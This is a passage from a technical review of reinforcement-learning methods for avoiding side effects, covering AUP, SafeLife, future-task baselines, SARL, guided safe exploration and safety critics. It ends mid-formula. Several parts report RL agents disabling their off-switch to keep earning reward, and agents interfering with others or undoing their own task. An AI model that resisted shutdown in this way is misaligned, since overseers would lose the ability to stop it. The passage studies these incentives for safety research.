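R is the task's reward, λ is the weight on the penalty, n is the number of auxiliary rewards and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, λ is 0.1 and an action earns a task reward of 1. If the auxiliary value is 2 after acting and 5 after waiting, the agent receives 1 − 0.1 × |2 − 5| = 0.7, so the action is worthwhile. If λ were 0.5, it would receive −0.5, and waiting, which never incurs a penalty, would look better.

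The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. If the action had raised the auxiliary value from 5 to 8, the agent would also have received 0.7. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, although a more capable agent is not obviously a harm. An agent that has been switched off can't earn any reward, so disabling the switch increases its auxiliary values compared with waiting for shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also get in the way of desirable changes.

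Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards can be random. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues assigned each state a random number between 0 and 1 as its auxiliary reward. They used 30 of these reward functions by default, but five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment gets in the way of making almost any product, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

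The full method passed all five tests. The agent avoided trapping the crate, bumping into a person and disabling the off-switch. It also didn't undo its own work after collecting the reward, or stop a pallet that was already on its way to somebody. But it planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off-switch, because it compared acting with waiting over only one step, and the shutdown came later than that.

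### SafeLife

Those worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead and changes by fixed rules. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three.

An agent walks around this grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. In *append* tasks it earns three points for each cell it creates in a blue target area, and in *prune* tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It gets another point for reaching the exit. Green cells don't affect the reward, but they are often close to the targets and easy to destroy. A square of four green cells will regrow if the agent removes one and walks away, because the gap has three living neighbours. If the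 agent removes two, each remaining cell has only one living neighbour, so the whole square disappears.

*Still* levels don't change unless the agent acts. *Spawn* levels also contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random, so the grid keeps changing whatever the agent does.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. Because a level may be chaotic, Wainwright and Eckersley let both versions run for another 1,000 steps and average how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the *earth mover's distance* between the two averages, the least total work needed to turn one into the other, so a perfectly safe agent scores zero. Moving a cell by k squares adds tanh(k/5) to the score, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell adds 1, so destroying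 the block of four adds 4.

The score is not used in training. Wainwright and Eckersley regard a training penalty on green cells as cheating, because the test is meant to show whether an agent can avoid harms that its designer didn't foresee. They tried a much simpler penalty, a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state, excluding the agent and its targets. On still append levels, a penalty of 1 per cell lowered performance from 0.48 to 0.42 of the maximum and side effects from 0.35 to 0.21. A penalty of 1.5 reduced side effects to 0.13 but also reduced performance to 0.26. On append levels with spawners, performance with a penalty of 1.5 was only 0.03.

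### How AUP performed on SafeLife

SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn about random rewards assigned to each one. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) therefore generated a single auxiliary reward automatically. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the grid. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, then reduced each image to one number. This number served as the auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen what it should represent. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.

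The agent then began learning its task, training with PPO on the penalised reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps while the auxiliary network stayed fixed. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because if the penalty is too strong early on, the agent avoids it by doing nothing and never learns the task.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO on four tasks, running PPO both without a penalty and with the changed-cell penalty at a weight of 1. For each task, they usually generated four sets of eight levels and trained with five random seeds per set.

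| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Changed-cell penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (few green cells) | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
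| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The changed-cell penalty did well on still levels because it nearly matches the score there. If nothing moves by itself, every missing green cell is also a changed cell. On levels with spawners, most changes have nothing to do with the agent, and the penalty outweighed the task reward. AUP was less effective than the changed-cell penalty on two of the still tasks, but it worked on all four tasks. It also let the agent move a crate and put it back later with little penalty, whereas the changed-cell penalty discouraged moving the crate at all.

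A penalty can't raise the best possible reward, so AUP's higher reward on two tasks must come from how the agents learned. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour, but they don't test this. AUP showed no such benefit on append-still, where agents took about 780 steps per episode with it, compared with 472 without a penalty. AUP also required about 8 hours of GPU time per run instead of 6.

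Turner and colleagues tried a second auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image, and the results varied by task. On prune-still-easy, it was no better than having no penalty. On append-spawn, it matched the first version's reward and removed 48% of the side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what had happened in the small grid worlds, and the paper doesn't explain why.

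Turner and colleagues also varied the number of training levels on append-still-easy, using 8, 16 or 32 levels, or a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. When the encoder produced a single number, reward also fell as the number of levels rose, perhaps because one number can't describe so many different grids. For every number of levels, even the worst AUP setting had a lower side-effect score than PPO without a penalty.

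The choice of levels may matter as much as their number. In this second set of runs, the default version of AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned 98% of its reward. In the main comparison, on the same task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as the unpenalised agent. The two experiments used different numbers of randomly generated level sets, and the paper's additional data suggest that AUP is sensitive to which levels are generated.

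Raising the final weight to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Turner and colleagues chose their settings on append-still-easy and kept them for the other tasks, apart from changes to the length and order of training. AUP got its best still-level result on the task used for tuning, so its weaker results on the other two still tasks are a better guide to what a designer could expect without retuning.

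The main comparison also tested every agent on the levels it had trained on. The runs with a new level in every episode come closer to a test on unseen levels. Their results are encouraging because an encoder that produced 16 numbers greatly reduced side effects without reducing reward, but those levels came from the same generator and had the same task. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents, by contrast, played 100 fixed benchmark levels, so the two papers' results for the changed-cell penalty aren't directly comparable.

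Turner and colleagues describe AUP as, to their knowledge, the first task-agnostic method to reduce side effects in complex environments while earning competitive reward. AUP is task-agnostic in the strict sense, because its encoder and auxiliary value don't use the task's reward. However, each run learned a new auxiliary value, and nobody reused one from an append task on a prune task in the same levels. The comparison also didn't include an agent with an explicit penalty for destroying green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley had good reason to rule out that penalty as a solution, but it is the task-specific constraint that AUP would have to match. The results therefore show that AUP is much better than no penalty, but not how far it falls short of a penalty written by a designer who knows what to protect. Miret and colleagues, also using SafeLife, did compare their reused safe policy with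 a penalty trained for each task.

### When the agent blocks changes caused by others

An agent that is penalized even for changes it doesn't cause has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Once the sushi is eaten, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent whose penalty uses that state as the baseline may take the sushi off the belt, even though its task is only to walk across the room.

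The changed-cell penalty had this effect in SafeLife. On prune levels with spawners, Wainwright and Eckersley found that a penalty of only 0.5 raised disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91 of the maximum, while damage to green cells fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. The agent had an incentive to clear away new yellow cells because that brought the grid closer to its starting state.

AUP mostly avoids this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the customer is going to eat the sushi anyway, the agent incurs no penalty for waiting. In the 2019 tests by Turner and colleagues, only the variant that used the starting state as its baseline stopped the moving pallet.

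Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason why side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They reward the agent for remaining able to complete a future task, drawn at random from all the states that a later user might want. In slightly simplified form, the extra reward is

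r_aux(s) = β Σ F(i) V_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and V_i(s) is γ^N if the agent needs N steps to complete that task from s. With γ = 0.9, a task two steps away contributes 0.81 before weighting by its probability, and an impossible task contributes nothing.

By itself, this reward encourages interference, because an agent that saves the sushi can still complete future tasks that need sushi. To test for this problem, Krakovna and colleagues remove the current task's reward and check whether any policy earns more extra reward than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, the world moves from state A to state B by default and can't return. An agent that holds the world in A can still let it move to B later. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains by holding the world in A unless tasks that need B are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need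 A.

They solve this by counting a future task only to the extent that it would have been possible by default. They imagine a second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the first had done nothing since the beginning of the episode. If the two agents need n and n′ steps to complete the task, its value is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The second agent can never serve the sushi, because the customer has eaten it, so the value is zero whether or not the first agent rescues the dish. But if a vase would have survived by default and both agents could put flowers in it within three steps, that task is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the first agent loses all of that value by breaking the vase.

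Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic. In their grid-world tests, an agent using an exact version of the method with the default comparison caused no side effects and never interfered. Without the comparison, the agent took the sushi in every episode. The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, so they also trained a neural network to estimate the values. The agent using the network averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. It interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes.

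Choosing between AUP's baseline and the future-task baseline involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. AUP's step-by-step comparison may penalize the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. The future-task baseline does give it a reason, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase would be intact.

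But the same comparison can encourage an agent to undo its own task. In a 2018 test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had done nothing, so several penalties with this baseline led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The future-task reward may well have the same weakness, because in deterministic environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, one of the measures that failed in this way. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both restore what would have happened without the agent, so the measure would have to account for the purpose of the task to distinguish the good correction from the bad one.

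Doing nothing isn't always a harmless default. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. A step-by-step comparison with doing nothing would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent might even treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but that rule is specific to driving, so a designer would need another one for cooking.

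### Whose options count, and how much?

All of these measures protect what the agent could do later. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, argue that safety also depends on what others can do. For example, an agent that carries a shared axe around all day keeps its own options open but prevents everyone else from using the axe. They propose adding the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward, weighted by how much the agent should care about them. They also describe a version that gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start, although an agent could still harm some interests if it did enough good elsewhere to compensate. Instead of a list of harms, the designer needs a reasonable guess at what other people want.

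*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives an example of why this matters outside grid worlds. A self-driving car that speeds through a puddle may soak a pedestrian. The splash hardly changes what the car can do next, so a measure based on the car's own options would barely register it. A designer who had thought of puddles could add a penalty for splashing people.

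Choosing the penalty's weight also remains a problem. In their 2020 grid-world tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and, for each agent, chose the highest that still allowed it to earn full reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. This rule is sensible, but it ties the weight to the task. Their 2018 tests chose the weight with the best score on a hidden measure that included safety, so the tuning used information about the harm even though the penalty did not.

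Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an alternative in which the designer sets a *slack*, the largest acceptable loss of task reward, and the agent minimises side effects within that limit. A slack of 5% is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.1, but the right amount still depends on how much damage users will tolerate. Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against the method for safety-critical harms because it prioritises the task over avoiding side effects.

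A brief search found no new SafeLife test from 2025 or 2026, so the 2020 results are still the main evidence on AUP in complex environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a similar penalty but counts only decreases in the auxiliary values. That choice led an agent to disable its off-switch in the 2019 tests. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt AUP's penalty to language-model agents. They adjust its weight after each observed failure because AUP has no principled way to choose a weight that meets a safety target. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on such agents has mostly looked at side effects during evaluation rather than training.

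## Can one safe policy, reused across tasks, replace a penalty for each task?

A side-effect penalty such as AUP becomes part of each task's reward, so every new agent has to learn the task and the penalty together. Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL), Miret and colleagues' method for reusing a safe policy, keeps the side-effect signal out of the task's reward. They claim that SARL matches task-specific penalties on both reward and safety, and that the safe policy works on new tasks without further training. Their experiments support reuse within one game, but are much weaker evidence that SARL matches task-specific penalties, because the penalty they tested was a general one with the same weight on every task.

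### How the safe policy influences a task agent

SARL has two agents. The *safe agent* has no task and trains only to minimise SafeLife's impact signal, which penalises changes to the grid at each step. The *task agent* learns its task with PPO, but its loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) has an extra term:

F = L_PPO + β D(π_task, π_safe).

L_PPO is the usual loss, D is a distance between the two agents' action probabilities, and β is a weight. The safe agent receives the same state as the task agent and outputs its own action probabilities, but it doesn't act in the task agent's levels. The task agent's loss rises as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Because the distance term changes only the task agent, a designer can train the safe agent once, freeze it and reuse it.

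Before SARL, researchers used distances between policies to share skills. Distral, cited in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026), learns a shared policy from behaviour common to several tasks and keeps each task's own policy close to it. In SARL, the shared policy represents caution instead of skill.

Suppose a task agent can either walk through a fragile green pattern or go around it. The task agent's probabilities are p = (0.9, 0.1) and the safe agent's are q = (0.1, 0.9). The *Jensen–Shannon distance*, one of the two that Miret and colleagues tried, starts from the average of the two policies, m = (0.5, 0.5), and takes the mean Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it:

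D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The first divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The second is the same by symmetry, so the distance is also about 0.37. With a weight of 0.01, it adds about 0.0037 to the loss. This small term can still affect training, which depends on how the loss changes with the policy, not on its size. In the same experiments, PPO's bonus for varied behaviour also had a weight of 0.01.

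The Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches when the two policies have no action in common. The KL divergence from the task policy to the safe one would be 1.76 in this example, and infinite if the safe agent never took an action that the task agent sometimes takes. Miret and colleagues also say that the Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality. Only the square root of their formula does, but the training doesn't depend on this property.

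The second option was the Wasserstein distance. This is the same earth mover's distance used in SafeLife's score, but applied to probability instead of cells. Turning p into q means moving 0.8 of the probability from one action to the other. If the actions are 1 unit apart, the distance is 0.8; if they are nearly equivalent and only 0.1 apart, it is 0.08. The exact distance is usually intractable to compute, so Miret and colleagues approximated it by summarising each policy's behaviour as points in a learned space and comparing the two sets of points.

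Neither distance measures harm directly. The safe agent's probabilities show which actions it prefers, but not whether the alternatives would destroy one cell or a whole pattern. A safe agent with no task can also do perfectly well on a still level by never moving, so penalizing distance from it may discourage harmless movement as well as damage. The weight on the distance has to be large enough to prevent damage but small enough to let the agent do its task.

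That weight depends on the reward, as a formula from Wang and Uchibe makes clear. If an agent maximises return minus 1/η times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, its best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp[η Q(s, a)],

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the penalty on later steps. In the green-pattern example, the reference policy prefers the detour by 9 to 1. The agent will prefer the shortcut once η times its advantage in value exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. With η = 1, a shortcut worth 0.3 more than the detour isn't enough. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and keeps the same η, the shortcut's advantage grows to roughly 3 and the agent takes it. SARL's distances and loss are different, but it also has to balance caution against a task. A reusable safe policy therefore doesn't come with a reusable weight.

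### Four tasks in one game

Miret and colleagues tested SARL on SafeLife's prune and append tasks, each in a still and a dynamic version. In the dynamic version, the grid also changes by itself. In some runs, the safe agent and the task agent trained at the same time, with the safe agent on its own levels. In the zero-shot runs, a safe agent from an earlier run stayed frozen while a new task agent trained.

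For the dynamic tasks, they chose the safe agent from the least similar setting. A safe agent trained on prune-still levels guided the agent on append-dynamic, and one trained on append-still guided the agent on prune-dynamic. The baseline was PPO with 0.3 times SafeLife's changed-cell penalty subtracted from its reward.

Every 100,000 steps, Miret and colleagues tested each task agent on 100 levels outside its training set. They kept the version with the shortest episodes, which they called the champion, and plotted its episode length, performance (the share of the possible reward it earned) and side-effect score.

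On prune-still, all the methods finished equally quickly. The baseline earned slightly less reward than SARL but had slightly fewer side effects. On append-still, the baseline roughly matched SARL on reward and side effects, but SARL with the Jensen–Shannon distance finished a little sooner.

The largest difference was on prune-dynamic. The baseline failed the task but did very little damage, apparently because it took very little action. Every version of SARL finished sooner and earned more reward, including those with a safe agent trained on append-still. On append-dynamic, the zero-shot versions only matched the baseline, while the versions trained from scratch finished sooner and earned slightly more reward than either. This task is an exception to Miret and colleagues' general claim that zero-shot transfer matched training from scratch. A stronger pull towards caution can't explain the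 shortfall, because the zero-shot runs used half the weight, 0.005 instead of 0.01, which should have left the task agent freer to pursue its reward.

SARL's advantage on prune-dynamic probably comes from how each method handles changes that the agent didn't cause. With a penalty of 0.3 per changed cell, ten new yellow cells reduce the baseline's reward by 3 points, as much as it earns by removing three red cells. SARL's task agent receives no such penalty, and its Jensen–Shannon term adds at most 0.007 to the loss for any state, however many cells have changed. The frozen safe agents also learned on still levels, where the agent causes nearly every change, so their training signal was more accurate than the baseline's on dynamic levels.

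### How demanding was the baseline?

The baseline and the safe agent learn from the same impact signal, so SARL compares two ways of using one general measure of change. Both methods miss any harm that this measure doesn't capture. The baseline is task-specific only in that each new agent trains with the penalty. As with AUP, an explicit penalty for destroying green cells would have been a more demanding comparison.

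The weight wasn't specific to a task either, since Miret and colleagues used 0.3 for all four. That is low compared with the original SafeLife paper, in which Wainwright and Eckersley judged a weight of 1 a good compromise on still levels. (Wainwright co-wrote both papers.) The original paper didn't test 0.3, but its results for 0 and 0.5 give some idea of what to expect. Each cell in the table shows the result without a penalty, then with a weight of 0.5.

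| Task | Share of possible reward | Steps per episode | Damage to green cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still | 0.48 → 0.48 | 499 → 569 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| prune-still | 0.76 → 0.70 | 69 → 87 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| append, with spawners | 0.48 → 0.39 | 867 → 999 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| prune, with spawners | 0.76 → 0.70 | 131 → 988 | 0.28 → 0.23 |

On append-still, a weight of 0.5 removed only about 6% of the damage. If a weight of 0.3 had a similarly small effect in SARL's experiments, matching it on that task is only weak evidence of safety. The two sets of runs clearly differed in some respects, because Miret and colleagues' baseline did much less on prune-dynamic than the agent in the last row. Their comparison didn't include an agent trained without any safety term, so the results don't show how much damage SARL prevents, or whether it prevents any on append-still.

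The last row also shows a problem with judging agents by episode length. With a weight of 0.5, the agent still earned 70% of the possible reward, yet its episodes ran almost to the limit of 1,000 steps. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that a new level with spawners quickly leads to large penalties, which discourages agents from starting one. Such an agent may do most of its work and then avoid the exit. Miret and colleagues took the long episodes on prune-dynamic as a sign that their baseline couldn't solve the task. The baseline's low reward supports that conclusion, but choosing the champion by length may have made the baseline look worse. If every version of an agent runs to the time limit, length hardly distinguishes a version that removes many red cells from one that removes few.

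Always keeping the fastest version of an agent probably also reduces safety, because it is likely to discard some of the more careful versions. On prune-still, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 and then to 2 reduced Wainwright and Eckersley's damage score from 0.27 to 0.19 and 0.10, but lengthened episodes from 69 steps to 153 and 562. Miret and colleagues also chose each champion on the same 100 levels they used for the results. No agent learned from those levels, but the scores are somewhat too favorable because each comes from the version that happened to do best there.

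Miret and colleagues write that their results depend strongly on the penalty weight and on β, and that changing either usually leads to non-linear trade-offs between episode length, reward and side effects. They chose settings that gave good results "in our best judgement" and left trade-off curves to future work. Without those curves, the small differences on prune-still could reflect the choice of 0.3 and 0.01 as much as the methods. The paper also plots its results without a table of values, so small gaps are hard to assess. The shorter abstract on the NeurIPS website doesn't include the claim of a match.

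The evidence for reuse is better, though narrow. The safe agent ignores the task's reward, so prune and append levels differ for it only in appearance and layout. The grid, the available actions and the rules for living cells stay the same, and the score counts damage to the same green cells. Moving from still to dynamic levels is a harder test because it adds changes the safe agent has never seen. SARL's success on prune-dynamic is therefore encouraging, but it is one result in one game. It also suggests a practical benefit, since the new task agent needs no impact signal of its own. An engineer who can measure damage only in a laboratory could train the safe agent there and use it where such measurements aren't available.

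SARL's results can't be compared directly with AUP's, even though both methods were tested in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues scored agents on their training levels, while Miret and colleagues scored selected champions on unseen levels. Only one task, append-still, has the same name in both papers. The side-effect scores also use different scales, and Turner and colleagues report their main results relative to an agent without a penalty, which SARL's experiments lack. The changed-cell penalty can't serve as a common baseline either, because its weight was 1 in one paper and 0.3 in the other. Miret and colleagues point out that the two methods could be combined, since a safe agent can learn from any side-effect signal, including AUP's.

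### Later methods that use a second policy

A brief search found no independent replication of SARL. The closest later method is SaGui ("safe guide"), which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) tested in the Safety Gym simulator in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*. Their guide trains in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. It receives a cost signal and a bonus for covering ground at each step, but no task reward. Without the bonus, the guide was safe but explored only a small area, and agents that learned from it needed more experience to find good policies.

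Once the task is known, a new policy called the student learns it under a cost budget. For each action, the student also receives the bonus

β ln(π_guide(a) / π_student(a)).

Suppose the student chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the guide would choose it with probability 0.1. The bonus is about −1.1 with β = 0.5, but only −0.11 with β = 0.05. SaGui sets β to the Lagrange multiplier from the student's own cost constraint, so the guide's influence grows while the student exceeds its cost limit and shrinks as the student becomes safe. SARL needs a hand-chosen weight instead. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a fixed weight and a steadily falling one were about as safe as SaGui's, but the student took longer to reach a high return.

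The guide can also take control. In the more successful version, the student starts each episode, and the guide chooses every action after the first unsafe event. Across three navigation environments with ten seeds each, this version kept average cost within budget throughout training on the new task. The only other method to do so had access to an expert policy already trained on that task. CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC, both learning from scratch, exceeded the budget early on and never became safe in the hardest environment. Starting these algorithms from a policy trained without the task's reward didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

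In a test directly relevant to SARL, Yang and colleagues let the student choose every action, so the guide influenced it only through the distance term. The student eventually became safe but went over budget early in training. Staying close to a safe policy may therefore be enough for a safe final agent but not for safe learning, a distinction that SARL's champion scores can't show. When the guide instead chose every action, training was safe, but the student didn't learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

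Wang and Uchibe's 2026 method applies the same idea within a single task. One policy seeks reward, another avoids punishment such as collisions, and each learns to stay close to the other. In a grid maze, a partner policy still early in training could become overconfident and stop the agent from learning where the dangers were. Mixing the partner's action probabilities with a uniform distribution fixed this. SARL may have a similar problem when both of its agents learn from scratch, because the task agent then stays close to a safe agent that hasn't yet learned what is safe. In simulated robot mazes, Wang and Uchibe's method had steadier collision rates than an earlier version whose two parts learned separately, and its routes were competitive in length. They didn't test whether the punishment-avoiding policy could help with another task.

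SaGui is stronger evidence than SARL that a reward-free policy can make learning safer, but it doesn't replace the constraint on the new task. The student still needs a cost signal and adjusts its own multiplier. All the target tasks involved reaching a goal, so the experiments don't show whether one guide would help with very different rewards. Yang and colleagues also leave the guide's training out of their totals, arguing that the amount per task becomes negligible if enough later tasks use the same guide.

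A guide will provably stay within budget on a new task if its expected costs there are the same as in training and the new budget is no tighter. If the costs change, or the new task leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, the guide may no longer be useful. The proof also doesn't cover the student, which has to depart from the guide's behaviour to complete the task.

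## What carries over when a learned estimate of danger moves to a new task?

SaGui transfers a way of behaving to a new task. A designer can instead transfer an estimate of how close the agent is to harm, and leave the response to each new task's policy. On simulated robots, such estimates have reduced accidents while agents learned related tasks, often without lowering reward. However, the estimate partly reflects how the agent behaved while collecting the original data, so it becomes less reliable when a new task puts the agent in different situations. Further training can correct the estimate, but the data for that training usually include more accidents.

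### Training a safety critic

A safety critic learns from a simple label. In Srinivasan and colleagues' version, I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, and every failure ends the episode. The critic's output, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted probability of failure after action a in state s. Its training target is

I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy chooses there, and γ is a discount factor for danger, separate from the one for reward. The task's reward doesn't appear in the target.

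Suppose a robot swings its arm towards a shelf of glasses. Nothing has broken yet, so I(s) = 0, and the critic's estimate for the next step is 0.4. With γ = 0.7, the default in these experiments, the target is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the current estimate is 0.10, the squared error is 0.0324, and training moves the estimate up towards 0.28. Over many updates, high estimates spread backwards from the broken glass to the movements that led to it.

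The agent rejects any action whose estimated danger is above a threshold, 0.1 by default. Suppose the policy gives a fast swing a probability of 0.5, a slow swing 0.3 and stopping 0.2, and the critic's danger estimates are 0.28, 0.06 and 0.01. The agent then can't choose the fast swing, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If every action it samples is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. In the experiments, these actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

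The policy's objective on the new task includes the term ν(0.1 − Q(s, a)) to discourage it from proposing the fast swing. The multiplier ν changes during training, as in the Lagrangian methods. With ν = 5, the term lowers the objective by 0.9 for the fast swing and raises it by 0.2 for the slow swing.

Discounting lowers the estimated danger of later failures, so a threshold of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of failure. With γ = 0.7, a fall certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the agent rejects the action. At seven steps, the value is about 0.08 and the agent allows the action. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that if it is too high, the critic gives high estimates to so many states that it can't distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones.

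The right discount factor and threshold also vary between problems. Across seven test problems, Thananjeyan and colleagues used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.85 and thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. Srinivasan and colleagues describe both settings as specific to the task and environment, and tune them before transfer because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe. A critic tuned on one task may therefore need different settings on another.

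### Faster walking and larger turns

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested transfer in three simulated settings. In each, the agent first trained where failures did no harm, then learned a target task while the critic restricted its actions. Their fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy and its multipliers but not the critic.

A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning to go faster, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. Another version kept the target speed the same but raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. Only the new speed is a change of task in the strict sense, because the added friction changes the environment.

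In the second setting, a five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees and then by 135. It dropped the cube least often with the critic, but it also turned the cube less successfully than it did without one. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can be too cautious here. In the third setting, an agent with unreliable steering had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. Every method learned to do this well, but only the agent with the critic was safe while learning, with a failure rate of 1%.

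The agent's route in the lava experiment also depended on the threshold. At 0.05, the agent took the long way around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between them.

The four safe methods used for comparison, including CPO, went through the same two phases of training, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. But the failure counts cover only the target task and exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted up to a million steps. The target tasks were also harder versions of the pre-training tasks, so the new policy probably visited many of the same states.

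### Recovery policies and instincts

Srinivasan and colleagues use one policy both to pursue the reward and to avoid danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues use two, a task policy that learns only from the reward and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the critic's estimate of danger. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated danger is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

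When the recovery policy overrides a dangerous action, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. If the task policy were trained only on the recovery action, it would never learn what happens when it proposes the dangerous one. For example, if the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs away, the task policy learns that its proposal moves the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

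In tests on six simulated problems, the recovery method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot, it was 3 times that of the next best method, but each algorithm had only three runs. In a simulated task that required lifting one block without toppling others, the recovery method had both the most successes and the fewest violations, provided that its recovery policy planned with a learned model of the dynamics. A version without such a model did much worse on the block tasks.

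One method compared with the recovery method was a task-specific penalty. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned its weight separately for each simulated problem, choosing values from 20 to 3,000. This makes it a more demanding baseline than the one in SARL, which used a single weight for four tasks. But the penalty agent learned about danger only from its own accidents, while the recovery method started with recorded violations. There were 363 unsafe states among 20,000 recorded steps for the block task, and 649 among 6,000 for the surgical robot. The published ratios don't count these recorded violations. The other constrained methods had the same records and the same kind of critic, so the comparison with them is better evidence for using two policies.

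Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. It was in control for at least 95% of violations in the block task, so the critic had usually detected the danger, though perhaps too late. With an obstacle that moved in and out of the workspace, the share was 55% without a learned model and 27% with one. On the surgical robot, the share was zero, so the critic had missed the danger every time and a better recovery policy would not have prevented those collisions.

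The recorded violations didn't have to come from the agent's own task. In most cases, the researchers steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. But they collected the records in the same environment where the agent later learned, and they didn't move a trained critic from one task to another.

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, did test such a move, using a network that blends actions instead of rejecting them. Their "instinct" receives the state and the action that the task policy proposes. It outputs its own action and a number m between 0 and 1, and the robot executes

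m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action).

If the policy outputs a forward speed of 1.0, the instinct outputs a reverse speed of 0.5 and m is 0.2, the robot reverses at 0.2. The value of m should be low near a hazard and close to 1 in open space.

The instinct trains on one task, alongside a frozen policy that has learned to reach goals in a world without hazards. This policy drives straight through hazards when they appear, so it provides plenty of examples. The instinct's reward at each step is

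(1 − hH) m r D,

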